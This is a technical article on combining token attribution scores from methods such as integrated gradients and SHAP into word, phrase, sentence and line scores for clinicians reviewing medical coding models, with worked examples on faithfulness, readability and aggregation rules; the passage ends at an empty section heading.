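# Grouping token explanations into sentences for clinical review: readability and faithfulness

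## Token scores and why they are hard to read in medical records

Some language models read medical records and predict which diagnoses each record supports. An attribution method explains a prediction by giving each token in the text an attribution score for its contribution to the output. Tokens are often shorter than a word and a record holds thousands of them, so many displays show one score for each phrase, sentence or line instead. A grouped explanation is usually meant for a person who has to check the model's work. Its value depends on whether that person can read it and whether it describes the model accurately, and it can meet one of these conditions without meeting the other.

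*An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records* (Edin, Borgholt and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a discharge summary, the account of a hospital stay that a clinician writes when the patient leaves. A 63-year-old woman with asthma, coronary artery disease and diabetes arrives from another hospital in septic shock, and her doctors find endocarditis, an infection of the inner lining of the heart. A model reads the summary and predicts code 421.0, acute and subacute bacterial endocarditis. Hospitals use such codes for billing and statistics, so a reviewer, in this case a professional medical coder, must accept or reject the code. The summary may be thousands of words long, and the coding system has more than 140,000 codes. Without an explanation, the coder has to search the text for the evidence.

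### From words to tokens

Before a language model processes a text, a program called a tokenizer splits it into tokens, which are pieces from a fixed vocabulary. Common words usually have their own tokens, but the tokenizer splits rare words into shorter tokens called subwords. *The Rise of Small Language Models in Healthcare* (2025), a survey, counts drug names and diagnosis codes among the difficult cases.

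The Jina tokenizer, which *MedEIR* (2025) compares with a purpose-built medical one, splits amoxicillin into "am", "ox", "ici" and "llin", and prednisone into "pre", "d", "nis" and "one". It splits myocardial infarction, a heart attack, into six pieces, one of which is "in". Such splits are common. In a collection of texts on drugs and their adverse effects, *An Information Extraction Study* (2023) found that a word in a drug name splits into about four pieces on average. This was true for the tokenizers of both BERT, a widely used general model, and BioClinicalBERT, a related clinical model.

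A vocabulary suited to medicine can keep more terms whole. *BioMegatron* (2020) found that the vocabulary of PubMedBERT, a biomedical model, split medical terms relatively rarely, and the medical tokenizer in *MedEIR* keeps "amoxicillin" as one token. But a team that has to explain an existing model must use that model's tokenizer.

So a coder who wants to know whether amoxicillin mattered gets four scores for fragments of the name and none for the whole name. The ending "-cillin" marks a family of antibiotics, but here the tokenizer cuts it in the middle. *What's in a Name?* (2026) gives some reason for caution about reading meaning into such fragments. It tested three language models on drug names and compared how much they depended on a name's affixes with two measures of how the tokenizer had cut the name. Neither measure correlated significantly with that dependence in any setting, so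 the cuts are a poor guide to which part of a name a model relies on.

### How the methods score a token

A positive attribution score means that a token pushed the output towards the predicted code, and a negative score means that it pushed the output away from that code. Some methods give only positive scores. Four methods are common in work on medical text.

**Integrated gradients** comes from Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*. The method compares the record with a baseline, an input that stands for the absence of any signal. A model represents each token as a list of numbers, its embedding, and for text the usual baseline sets all of these to zero. The method then moves in a straight line from the baseline to the real record and measures the gradient along the way, that is, how much the output would change for a tiny change in each number:

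$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\,d\alpha$$

Here $F$ is the model's output, $x_i$ is one of the numbers that represent the record, $x'_i$ is its baseline value, and $\alpha$ runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the record. The gradient at the record alone can mislead, because it can be zero even for an input that raised the output. Sundararajan and colleagues give the example of a function that rises from 0 to 1 as its input goes from 0 to 1 and is flat after that. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so a method that used only this gradient would give the input a score of 0, although the input caused the whole rise. Integrated gradients gives it a score of 1. A model that already gives endocarditis a probability near 1 may be in a similarly flat region. Software replaces the integral with a sum over 20 to 300 steps, which in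 the experience of Sundararajan and colleagues comes within 5% of the true value.

**SHAP** applies a formula from game theory, the Shapley value, which divides a payout among players who earned it together. Lundberg and Lee (2017), in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, brought it to bear on a whole family of attribution methods. For text, the players are the tokens and the payout is the model's output. Imagine adding the tokens to an empty record one at a time, in random order, and noting how far the output moves when token $i$ arrives. The token's score is the average movement over all possible orders:

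$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

$N$ is the set of all $n$ tokens, $v(S)$ is the output when only the tokens in $S$ are present, and the fraction is the probability that exactly those tokens came before $i$.

Suppose a record contains only two tokens, "MSSA" (a bacterium) and "endocarditis". Suppose also that the model gives code 421.0 a probability of 0.05 with neither token, 0.15 with "MSSA" alone, 0.65 with "endocarditis" alone and 0.95 with both. "MSSA" adds 0.10 if it comes first and 0.30 if it comes second, so its score is the average, 0.20. "Endocarditis" adds 0.60 if it comes first and 0.80 if it comes second, so its score is 0.70.

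Two tokens have four subsets to try, and $n$ tokens have $2^n$. In *More Than Words*, Zafar, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) call the exact computation infeasible even at 30 features. KernelSHAP, an approximation by Lundberg and Lee, runs the model on a sample of the subsets and fits a weighted regression to the results. It is still slow on long text. Edin and colleagues needed about 45 minutes on an A100, a data-centre processor, to explain a single record. The developer must also decide how to represent an "absent" token, because the model cannot take a gap as input. Zafar and colleagues replace the token with the vocabulary's "unknown word" token.

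**LIME** also hides random sets of tokens and records how the output changes. It then fits a simple linear model to these trials, giving more weight to those closer to the original text, and uses the coefficients as scores. Formally, the fitted model $g$ minimises $L(f, g, \pi) + \Omega(g)$, where $L$ is the weighted error against the real model $f$, $\pi$ supplies the weights and $\Omega$ penalises complexity. Lundberg and Lee showed that one particular choice of $L$, $\pi$ and $\Omega$ yields the Shapley values. LIME's usual choices are rules of thumb that do not yield these values, so the fitted model may not match the real output even on the record being explained.

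Most studies of explainable medical coding have used **attention weights**, probably in part because they need no extra computation. An attention layer sets how much each position in the text contributes to the next stage of processing, and a display can show these weights as if they were attribution scores. Sundararajan and colleagues object that a token can also influence the output by routes that the weights leave out. In addition, by the last layer, the numbers at a given position may hold information from other parts of the record. When Edin and colleagues trained the same coding model ten times from different random starting points, they found that attention often gave high scores to punctuation and other tokens without a letter or digit. The quality of the attention explanations also varied about three times as much between runs as that of gradient-based ones. They suspect that the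 model stores context in these tokens, in different places each time it is trained.

### Why adding the scores looks harmless

Integrated gradients and SHAP share a property called additivity (also completeness, or local accuracy). The token scores sum to the difference between the output for the record and the output for the baseline:

$$\sum_i \phi_i = f(x) - f(x')$$

In the invented example, the scores of 0.20 and 0.70 add up to 0.90, which is the difference between the outputs of 0.95 and 0.05. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe this equation as the closest thing the field has to a universal target. It also gives developers an easy test. Sundararajan and colleagues advise them to compare the sum of the scores with the difference in outputs and to use more steps if the two disagree.

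Token scores can be combined into sentence scores by addition. If each token belongs to exactly one sentence, the sentence scores have the same total as the token scores. Some other rules, such as averaging, change the total. Zafar and colleagues derive sentence scores from SHAP and integrated gradients by addition. They justify this by additivity and the common assumption that features are independent, but the words in a clinical sentence plainly depend on each other.

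Additivity fixes the sum of the token scores but not how that sum is divided among the tokens. Sarpong and Commey show this with a model that multiplies two inputs, $f(x_1, x_2) = x_1 x_2$, at the point where both equal 1. Against a baseline of (0, 0), integrated gradients gives each input a score of 1/2. Against a baseline of (1, 0), it gives the first input 0 and the second input 1. Both sets of scores add up to 1, and both are correct, because each measures the change from a different baseline. If the two inputs were in different sentences, a developer who switched from the first baseline to the second would reduce one sentence's share of the credit from half to none.

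The choice of method can have the same effect. For a model that returns the smaller of its two inputs, with inputs of 1 and 3 and a baseline of zero, integrated gradients gives all the credit to the first input, while the Shapley value splits it evenly. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring one result over the other is somewhat subjective. Methods also disagree on real models. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks in which the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5.

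Token scores can also easily lose additivity before any grouping starts. Integrated gradients produces a score for each of the hundreds of numbers in a token's embedding, which the software must reduce to one score per token. Adding them preserves the total. Edin and colleagues instead took the L2 norm, the square root of the sum of squares. This suits their purpose of ranking tokens, but a norm is never negative, so the scores cannot show evidence against a code, and they generally no longer sum to the change in output. Attention weights have a different problem, because in their model the weights for a code always sum to one, whether the code's predicted probability is high or low. Anyone who plans to add up token scores should first check how the software calculated them.

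### Faithfulness, plausibility and readability

Faithfulness is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model used. Plausibility is how convincing the explanation looks to a person, whether or not it is faithful. Readability is how quickly and correctly a person can understand the explanation. People confuse these properties, partly because a good explanation would have all three.

An invented case shows how an explanation can be faithful without being readable or convincing. Suppose that the model for code 421.0 has learned a shortcut. In its training records, patients with endocarditis often went home with a referral to an infusion clinic, and the model now relies almost entirely on the words of that referral. A full printout of token scores, with most of the weight on fragments of the referral line, is faithful. But the coder cannot take in well over a thousand numbers in a reasonable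 time, and a clinic referral would not persuade her that the patient had endocarditis.

If the display instead coloured forty scattered mentions of fever, heart murmurs and blood cultures across the whole summary, the clinician would have to search the pages at length to find them. She would find the evidence convincing, even though the model used none of it. This display would be plausible, but neither readable nor faithful to the model. If the software highlighted only the line "Lives with her daughter", the clinician could read it at a glance, but she would learn nothing from it about the diagnosis or the model.

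An explanation is dangerous when it is readable and convincing but not faithful. Code 421.0 happens to be right for this patient, but the next patient may have the same referral because of a bone infection. The model will predict endocarditis again, and a display that highlights fever and positive cultures will again look like good evidence. Edin and colleagues warn that such explanations could persuade coders to accept wrong codes, at a risk to patients, and argue for putting faithfulness first. Their reasoning seems right, because when a model relies on irrelevant text, an explanation can look plausible only by leaving out what the model did.

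### What a reviewer faces at token level

In *Extend and Explain*, Stremmel, Hill and colleagues (2022) measured the length of records in two large collections. In 11,371 discharge summaries from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care stays at a Boston hospital, the median length was 1,430 subwords, and the middle half of the summaries ran from 1,029 to 1,929. Medical charts from the company Optum, which join the notes of many visits into one document, had a median of 4,043. A quarter of them exceeded 9,142, and over 95% were shorter than 32,768. Counts for raw text would be higher, because the team removed most punctuation first. Edin and colleagues kept punctuation, and 32.2% of all tokens in their test records had no letter or digit.

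One prediction on a median discharge summary therefore has 1,430 scores. Each diagnosis has its own set, and the median summary in MIMIC-III has five diagnoses, or about 7,150 scores in total. When Stremmel and colleagues planned a review by clinicians, they estimated that one person could judge 200 blocks of ten tokens an hour, each against a single diagnosis. At that pace, a median summary would take about 43 minutes per diagnosis, and a median chart two hours.

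No coder will work that way, so displays colour only the strongest tokens, which creates other problems. Zafar and colleagues point out that highlighted tokens lose their context and that there are often too many of them, including duplicates and synonyms. They add that the tokens are scattered through the text, so the reader has to piece them together. Clinicians also complain when function words such as "of" are coloured.

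Medical shorthand makes the loss of context worse. In the study by Stremmel and colleagues, one block of text that clinicians judged informative contained the tokens "s", "p" and "cabg". Together they mean "status post coronary artery bypass grafting", which tells the reader that the patient has had the operation. A coder who sees only the "p" highlighted cannot check it against a diagnosis.

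## Choosing the unit: words, phrases, sentences, lines or fixed blocks

To group token scores, a developer must first decide where each unit of text begins and ends. Larger units give the reviewer enough text to judge a score but show less exactly where it came from. The choice is harder for clinical notes because much of their text does not divide neatly into phrases or sentences.

### Words

The simplest grouping joins subwords back into words. Software can then give "amoxicillin" one score instead of a separate score for each of its four subwords. *Can human clinical rationales improve the performance and explainability of clinical text* (2025), a study of a model that identifies where a cancer began, did this by averaging the subwords' attention scores.

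A coder can find a highlighted word in the record and notice if it is odd, but a single word is rarely evidence for a diagnosis. Miok, Klemen and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges in Explaining Pretrained Clinical Text Classifiers*, trained a model on 467 discharge summaries of patients with kidney stones to predict whether each stay was longer than the median. They used LIME to find the ten most influential words in each of 20 summaries. The most frequent included "no", "and" and "Your", along with numbers and underscores. Terms with several words, such as "chronic kidney disease", were split into separate words.

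After the team filtered out function words and symbols, the list contained "pain", "blood", "cystoscopy" and "ureteral". It looks much better, but Miok and colleagues warn that such filters can discard words that matter in context. Dropping "no" from "no fever", for example, reverses the meaning. If the model does rely on underscores, filtering them out also hides a fault that the reviewer should know about.

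### Phrases and clinical entities

A phrase keeps related words together. A program called a chunker can find phrases by dividing a sentence into short grammatical groups such as "the ships". SHAP can also build phrases from a tree of neighbouring tokens, as a later section explains. Kamp, Beinborn and Fokkens (2024), in *The Role of Syntactic Span Preferences in Post-Hoc Explanation Disagreement*, used a chunker to study why attribution methods disagree. They applied six methods to one model, which judged how pairs of everyday sentences relate, and compared each method's highest-ranked tokens. Agreement between pairs of methods averaged 0.61 for tokens and 0.69 for phrases, on a scale from 0.5 (no overlap) to 1 (full overlap). Some of the disagreement was within phrases. When one method picked the noun in a phrase like "the ships", another picked "the" about half of the time.

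However, methods are also more likely to agree by chance when the units are larger. When Kamp and colleagues shuffled each method's scores and compared the result with the original, the overlap averaged about 0.58 for tokens and 0.66 for phrases. The real methods beat chance by about 0.03 for both, so agreement between two methods on a phrase is only weak support for either. Kamp and colleagues also caution that the choice between a noun and its modifier can matter a great deal in other tasks. Medical coding is one such task, because "left" in "left frozen shoulder" helps determine the code.

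In *Less is More*, Douglas, Gan and colleagues (2025) used clinical entities as the unit: disorders, findings, procedures, medications and relevant circumstances such as allergies. They trained a model to find each entity together with its qualifiers, such as the side of the body or the severity. If the coding model gives a high score to the token "Heart", the display highlights all of "Heart failure with preserved ejection fraction".

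The team tested this on discharge summaries in which annotators had marked the evidence for each code, and counted only codes that the model predicted correctly. About 65% of the entity spans matched the annotators' exactly, the same share as for token highlights from a model that read the full text. Only 6.9% of the entity spans were incomplete, compared with 19.5% for the full-text model. However, more of them went beyond the marked evidence (20.4% compared with 9.7%), often because they included useful detail, and more missed it entirely (7.4% compared with 5.4%).

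The program that finds entities produces these more complete spans, so a high score for "Heart" does not show that the coding model used "preserved ejection fraction". Douglas and colleagues acknowledge that their method improves plausibility without directly addressing faithfulness. Entity units suit a coder who wants to find the evidence for a code quickly, but an auditor who suspects a shortcut also needs to see the text outside the entities.

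### Sentences

A sentence usually makes a complete claim, so a coder can read it and decide whether it supports the diagnosis. It also keeps a negation with the finding it negates, as in "no fever". Most software finds sentences by looking for full stops and similar marks, with extra rules for abbreviations. This works for more than 95% of boundaries in well-formed English, but clinical notes often lack these marks.

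Knoll, Lindemann and colleagues (2019), in *Recurrent Deep Network Models for Clinical NLP Tasks*, had two annotators mark the sentences in 749 notes from MIMIC-III and 952 from Fairview Health Services, counting headings and list items as sentences. Closing punctuation was missing from 25.4% of the MIMIC-III sentences and 53.8% of the Fairview sentences. A splitter that relies on full stops will join such a sentence to the text that follows.

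Full stops also appear where no sentence ends. *Cohort Selection for Clinical Trials From Longitudinal Patient Records* gives the examples "vit. D" and "q. Sunday", in which a capital letter follows the full stop as it would in a new sentence. It deletes these full stops before splitting the text. For an explanation, the developer should do this on a copy of the text, so that the units still line up with the tokens the model read.

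Line breaks are harder to handle, because some end a sentence and others only wrap it at the edge of the page. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) describes a common procedure for general text: split at every line break, then run a standard English sentence splitter on each piece. Suppose that a note in the endocarditis case contains this sentence, wrapped over two lines:

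> Echocardiogram showed no evidence of
> vegetation on the mitral valve.

A vegetation is a clump of bacteria and clotted blood on a heart valve and is a typical sign of endocarditis. The procedure would turn the second line into a unit of its own, and a coder could easily take that unit as strong evidence for code 421.0. But if the developer removes all line breaks, the items in lists run together. *Adverse drug event detection using natural language processing*, a review, reports that line breaks often mark the ends of clinical sentences and that generic splitters handle them badly. Four of the studies it covers built their own tools.

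Laboratory tables are not written in sentences. Knoll's annotators put numeric tables, lists of results and vital signs in a separate category, together with any text they could not divide confidently. This category contained 29.1% of the tokens in the MIMIC-III notes and 8.5% in the Fairview notes. A value such as "14.2" cannot be interpreted without the name of the test and usually the date, so the natural unit is a table row with its column headings.

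*Prevalence and Sources of Duplicate Information in the Electronic Medical Record* (Steinkamp, Kantrowitz and Airan-Javia, 2022) found that 50.1% of the words in 104 million clinical notes duplicated earlier documentation. If a sentence is pasted into three progress notes, an attribution method may divide the credit among the copies, so that none ranks highly. A display can link identical sentences, but it should keep their dates, because a finding from Monday may no longer be true on Friday.

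A sentence splitter trained on clinical notes does better than general rules if the training notes resemble the notes it will split. Knoll and colleagues measured this with F1, which combines precision (the share of predicted boundaries that are correct) and recall (the share of true boundaries that the tool finds). On unseen Fairview notes, their network scored 89.5 out of 100 after training on MIMIC-III alone and 96 after training on both MIMIC-III and Fairview notes. These figures exclude tables and other text in the separate category.

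Even a correctly split sentence can be too large. Ando, Okumura and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring optimal granularity for extractive summarization of unstructured health records*, tried to rebuild Japanese discharge summaries from pieces of the daily notes. They compared whole sentences, grammatical clauses and "clinical segments", which each hold one medical event or judgement. One rule separates a test result from its interpretation, so "creatinine kinase was 4512" and "which was highly elevated" become two segments. Segments scored 36.15 for word overlap with the physicians' summaries, compared with 31.91 for sentences and 25.18 for clauses. The result may not carry over to explanations of English notes, because the task was summarisation and Japanese clauses are often very short. But it suggests that physicians select information in pieces smaller than a sentence, and a coder may want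 to do the same when one sentence mentions three diagnoses.

### Lines and fixed blocks

Software splits text into lines by cutting it at each line break. This suits medication lists, problem lists and laboratory tables, where each line holds one item that a coder can check separately. It fails on wrapped prose, as in the echocardiogram example.

*Unsupervised extraction, labelling and clustering of segments from clinical notes* (2022) gives a more careful rule, written for the records of breast cancer patients. A line break ends the unit unless the line before it contains only a title, or the line after it is indented or has a dash or bullet point. This keeps a title with the first text below it and keeps an indented list together. The rule needs adjusting for each hospital, language and specialty because formatting differs so much.

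A fixed block is a set number of consecutive tokens, such as the ten-token blocks that Stremmel and colleagues tested with clinicians. Blocks don't depend on punctuation or layout, so they work on any note. Their equal lengths also make their scores easier to compare. But a boundary can fall anywhere, including between "no evidence of" and "vegetation", so a reviewer needs to see the text on either side.

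### Keeping the heading with the text

Suppose a note has the heading "Family history" above a line that contains only "colon cancer". A model predicts that the patient has colon cancer, and the display highlights that line. A coder who is shown only the line sees direct support for the code. She needs the heading to see that the cancer was a relative's and that the model has probably made a mistake.

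The remedy is to attach the heading to every unit below it, so that the display reads "Family history: colon cancer". The heading's tokens should count only once, as a separate unit. If the developer adds those tokens' scores to every line in the section, the unit scores will no longer add up to the same total as the token scores. Douglas and colleagues apply a similar remedy to the model's input text. They keep the section headings and put "Family history:" in front of disorders that belong to someone other than the patient.

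To attach headings automatically, software has to know where each section starts. *CNSight* (Surana, Law and colleagues, 2025) compared tools for this using 1,000 notes from MIMIC-IV, a newer collection from the same hospital as MIMIC-III. In one test, each tool had to label 17,487 pre-split pieces of text by section. In the other, it had to find the section boundaries in continuous text. Neither test measured how well a tool splits text into sentences.

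| Tool | Naming the section (F1) | Finding boundaries (F1) | Average |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| MedSpaCy (rule-based clinical toolkit) | 78.0 | 88.3 | 83.2 |
| Logistic regression | 74.3 | not tested | 74.3 |
| GPT-5-mini | 80.8 | 63.9 | 72.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 78.5 | 60.8 | 69.7 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | 76.5 | 47.8 | 62.2 |
| LLaMA-2-7B | 8.9 | 52.4 | 30.7 |
| MedAlpaca-7B | 0.6 | 38.6 | 19.6 |
| Meditron-7B | 0.3 | 0.0 | 0.2 |

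The abstract of *CNSight* names GPT-5-mini as the best performer, but MedSpaCy has a clearly higher average. GPT-5-mini was slightly better at naming sections but found only 50.2% of the boundaries, while MedSpaCy found 83.0%. Boundaries matter more for a display with attached headings, because if the tool misses the end of "Family history", the patient's own illnesses may appear under that heading. Surana and colleagues found no statistically significant difference among the models overall (p = 0.18), and all the notes came from one hospital, so the ranking may differ elsewhere.

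Isolated fragments are a particular risk. In the study, non-expert annotators and several tools labelled ambiguous rows, mostly pieces of headings and demographic details. The annotators chose "other" for about half of them. One version of MedSpaCy labelled 120 of 129 such rows "family history".

Tools trained on general notes can also do worse on specialist ones. Karacan, Di Eugenio and Thornton (2026), in *Bridging the Domain Divide*, trained models to label each line of MIMIC-III notes with its section, then tested them on 100 obstetric notes. The best of these models had an F1 of 66 on the obstetric notes, down from 78 on MIMIC-III. Llama 3.3-70B, a general language model with no training for the task, reached 86 on the obstetric notes, partly because there were fewer labels to choose from. But language models sometimes invent headings. Mistral-7B did so for 17.6% of the obstetric lines,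 and Llama 3.3-70B for 0.09%. It is safer to copy the heading from the record where there is one, and to mark any heading that software has inferred.

### Shortening the record before prediction

Grouping leaves the model and its input unchanged. Some systems instead shorten the record first and give the model only what remains. The result can look like a grouped explanation because the reviewer sees a few phrases, but it explains a prediction made from the shortened record rather than the full one.

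Miok, Škrlj and colleagues did this with the same kind of kidney-stone summaries in *TT-XAI* (2025). They automatically extracted up to 512 key phrases from each summary and used these phrases, instead of the full text, as input to a classifier. With a limit of 512 tokens, F1 rose from 66.5 for the original text to 76.7 for the key phrases. Part of the gain may be because the phrases could come from anywhere in a long summary, while the limit cut the original text short.

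The team also changed LIME so that it hid only key phrases and clinical entities. In 20 cases, deleting this version's top-ranked words lowered the predicted probability more than deleting ordinary LIME's top-ranked words. The average area under the curve was 0.668 compared with 0.742, where lower is better. But this version can't score a word outside the chosen set, however much that word affects the output.

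In the endocarditis example, this could hide the referral to the infusion clinic. If the extraction step drops the referral and a new model receives only the key phrases, the new model cannot use that shortcut, which is an improvement. But if the hospital still runs the old model on full records, an explanation of the new model does not show the coder why the old model predicted endocarditis.

The entity system by Douglas and colleagues also shortens the record to 22% of the original text, cutting the median summary from 1,627 words to 353. The coding model's F1 across all code assignments fell only from 59.6 to 58.8, and training took less than half as long. A hospital may reasonably accept that trade, but it then has to use the model trained on shortened text for its predictions as well as its explanations. The reviewer should also be able to open the full record, because the extraction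 step can miss an entity or wrongly discard one as negated.

### Matching the unit to the note and the task

Most records mix several kinds of text, so one display may need more than one unit.

| Unit | Suitable notes | Suitable review task | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word | Any note | Looking for odd cues, such as underscores or a clinic's name | Keep function words and symbols visible |
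| Phrase or clinical entity | Discharge summaries, problem lists | Finding the evidence for a code, with side and severity | Show which token had the high score |
| Clinical segment | Long sentences with several findings | Checking one finding at a time | Test the splitter on local notes |
| Sentence | Narrative such as the hospital course or a radiology impression | Deciding whether a statement supports a diagnosis | Repair wrapped lines before splitting |
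| Line or table row | Medication lists, laboratory results, vital signs | Checking single items and values | Attach section and column headings |
| Fixed block | Notes with unreliable punctuation and layout | Screening long charts for influential passages | Show the text on either side |

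## Combining token scores into one score per sentence

After dividing a record into units, the software has to combine the scores inside each unit into one. In their paper on *Inseq*, a software library for explaining text generators, Sarti, Feldhus and colleagues (2023) call this step "fundamental but often overlooked". With integrated gradients, the software first combines the scores for the numbers in a token's embedding into one token score, then combines the subword scores into a word score, and then the word scores into a sentence score. The developer picks a rule each of the three times, and the choice can change which sentence looks most important.

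The table gives four basic rules. $u_{tk}$ is the score of embedding dimension $k$ in token $t$, $a_t$ is the score of token $t$, and $b_w$ is the score of word $w$. Each token has $d$ dimensions, word $w$ has $n_w$ subwords, and sentence $s$ has $m_s$ words.

| Rule | Dimensions to token | Subwords to word | Words to sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | $\sum_k u_{tk}$ | $\sum_{t \in w} a_t$ | $\sum_{w \in s} b_w$ |
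| Mean | $\frac{1}{d}\sum_k u_{tk}$ | $\frac{1}{n_w}\sum_{t \in w} a_t$ | $\frac{1}{m_s}\sum_{w \in s} b_w$ |
| Maximum | $\max_k \lvert u_{tk} \rvert$ | $\max_{t \in w} \lvert a_t \rvert$ | $\max_{w \in s} \lvert b_w \rvert$ |
| Absolute sum | $\sum_k \lvert u_{tk} \rvert$ | $\sum_{t \in w} \lvert a_t \rvert$ | $\sum_{w \in s} \lvert b_w \rvert$ |

The sum shows the net effect and its direction, but not whether the token scores had the same sign. The mean also shows direction, but doesn't reflect the number of tokens. The maximum keeps only the strongest token score. The version in the table ignores signs; a variant that takes the highest signed score will miss strong evidence against a code. The absolute sum shows the total amount of influence, but not its direction.

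Only the signed sum preserves additivity, and only if the developer uses it at every step:

$$\sum_s \sum_{w \in s} \sum_{t \in w} \sum_k u_{tk} = f(x) - f(x')$$

A different rule at any one step generally breaks the equation, even if the other two steps are sums.

### From embedding dimensions to a token

At this first step, the sum and the mean rank tokens identically, because the mean is the sum divided by the number of dimensions, $d$, which is the same for every token. The maximum would keep only one dimension out of hundreds, and a single dimension rarely means anything to a reviewer.

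Many developers instead use the L2 norm, $\sqrt{\sum_k u_{tk}^2}$, which is unsigned like the absolute sum (also called the L1 norm). For example, if embeddings had only two dimensions, a token with scores of 0.5 and −0.5 would have a sum of 0 and an L2 norm of 0.71. A token with scores of 0.3 and 0.3 would have a sum of 0.6 and an L2 norm of 0.42. The sum ranks the second token higher because it moved the output further, while the L2 norm ranks the first token higher because its individual scores are larger in magnitude, even though they cancel when added.

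Zaman and Belinkov (2022), in *A Multilingual Perspective Towards the Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, compared the L2 norm with the mean on models that judge how two sentences relate. They tested five attribution methods, each applied to two versions of the output. On comprehensiveness, the fall in predicted probability after removing the top-ranked tokens, L2 scored higher in eight of the ten comparisons, but the margins were small. For integrated gradients applied to the top prediction, the probability fell by 0.310 with L2 and 0.304 with the mean. Neither rule had a clear advantage on a companion measure that keeps only the top tokens. Zaman and Belinkov argue that such measures barely distinguish between the methods, because deleting words produces text unlike anything in the model's training.

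Since the mean and the sum give the same ranking, this result also counts against the signed sum, which additivity requires. In a second test, which also favored L2, Zaman and Belinkov gave the model a sentence and its translation and checked whether matching words had similar scores. For integrated gradients, the correlation was 0.19 with the mean and 0.61 with L2. But layer activation, which uses the size of the model's internal signals regardless of the predicted class, reached 0.70 with L2. High agreement between translations may therefore partly reflect stable properties of the words, whatever their effect on the prediction.

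Bastings, Ebert and colleagues (2021), in *Will You Find These Shortcuts?*, inserted artificial tokens into training texts so that these tokens determined the label. They confirmed that the models relied on these tokens, then checked whether each method ranked them first. On BERT, ranking tokens by the L1 or L2 norm of the gradient gave a precision of 87% to 100%, while ranking by the mean gave 34% to 46%. On an LSTM, an older type of network, the L2 norm's precision was only 50% to 56% when the label depended on two inserted tokens.

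This comparison is only indirectly relevant to additive scores. A plain gradient measures how sensitive the output is to a token rather than how much the token contributed, so its mean is not additive. But Bastings and colleagues also tested integrated gradients with a signed sum. With the usual all-zero baseline on BERT, its precision was 29% to 59%. A team using that configuration might miss something like the infusion-clinic shortcut, even though the scores add up correctly.

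Later work gives some further support for norms. *Can Input Attributions Explain Inductive Reasoning in In-Context Learning?* (Ye, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2024) tested language models with 2 to 27 billion parameters on lists of examples in which only one example revealed the rule to follow. The L1 norm of the gradient frequently outperformed integrated gradients at finding that example, though no method was reliable across tasks and models. The study did not compare the L2 norm with the mean, and none of these three studies used clinical text.

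The L2 norm is still used for medical coding. *The Anatomy of Evidence* (2025) explains codes with AttInGrad, which multiplies a token's attention weight by the L2 norm of its gradient-based scores. These scores are unsigned, so adding them up over a sentence gives an absolute sum, even if it has another name in the software.

### From subwords to a word

Suppose a tokenizer splits "furosemide", a drug that removes excess fluid, into three subwords with a score of 0.3 each. The sum and the absolute sum are both 0.9, and the mean and the maximum are both 0.3. Using the mean keeps a word from gaining importance just because the tokenizer cut it into more pieces. But if the three pieces together moved the output by 0.9, the mean leaves out two thirds of that effect.

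The subwords of a word may also have scores with opposite signs. For example, scores of 0.4, −0.3 and 0.2 have a signed sum of 0.3 and an absolute sum of 0.9. The signed sum discards little useful information here, because the reviewer reads the whole word and can't check a fragment against the patient's condition. It is therefore a sensible default at this step for any method with additive scores.

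Some studies take shortcuts when combining token scores. For example, Sarti and colleagues used only the first token's score when a Turkish job title had several tokens. On clinical text, that rule would give "amoxicillin" the score of its first token, "am".

The order of the steps can also affect the score. *Inseq* lets a developer merge subwords before combining the embedding dimensions. With sums, either order gives the same score, but with the L2 norm the two orders may give different scores. If two subwords have scores of (0.5, 0) and (−0.5, 0), adding them first gives (0, 0), which has a norm of 0. Taking each norm first and then adding gives 1. A developer who reports only "L2 aggregation" leaves out the order, which another team would need to reproduce the scores.

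### From words to a sentence

An invented example shows how much the rules' results can differ. A model predicts heart failure from a four-sentence note. The scores are on the log-odds scale, so their total can exceed 1.

- **A:** "Denies chest pain", with scores of −0.6, 0.3 and 0.3.
- **B:** "Started furosemide 40 mg IV for volume overload with good response", which has 13 tokens. The three subwords of the drug name score 0.3 each, "volume" 0.1, "overload" 0.3 and the rest zero.
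- **C:** A sentence of 40 tokens about discharge arrangements, each with a score of 0.02.
- **D:** "BNP 1,840 today", with scores of 0.1, 0.5 and 0. BNP is a substance in the blood that rises in heart failure.

The next table applies each rule directly to the tokens.

| Sentence | Tokens | Sum | Mean | Largest absolute score | Absolute sum |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| A | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.20 |
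| B | 13 | 1.30 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| C | 40 | 0.80 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.80 |
| D | 3 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
| Total | 59 | 2.70 | 0.32 | 1.42 | 3.90 |
| Ranking | | B, C, D, A | D, B, C, A | A, D, B, C | B, A, C, D |

The token scores add up to 2.70, so the note moved the output by 2.70 from the baseline. Only the sum column adds up to this total. A display limited to the top sentence would show the furosemide, the BNP result or the denial of chest pain, depending on the rule for combining scores.

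The way the software combines subwords into words affects the sentence scores. If it adds the subwords of "furosemide" to give the word a score of 0.9, the largest absolute score in B rises from 0.3 to 0.9, and B moves from third place to first when sentences are ranked by that value. If it averages the subwords and then adds the word scores, B's score falls from 1.30 to 0.70. B then ranks below C (treating each token of C as a whole word), although the model and the token scores have not changed.

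Ye and colleagues added the token scores within each example and found the same overall trend when they took the maximum instead. But their examples were only a few tokens long, and clinical sentences vary far more in length, so the result is weak evidence that the choice between sum and maximum matters little for a discharge summary.

### When evidence cancels

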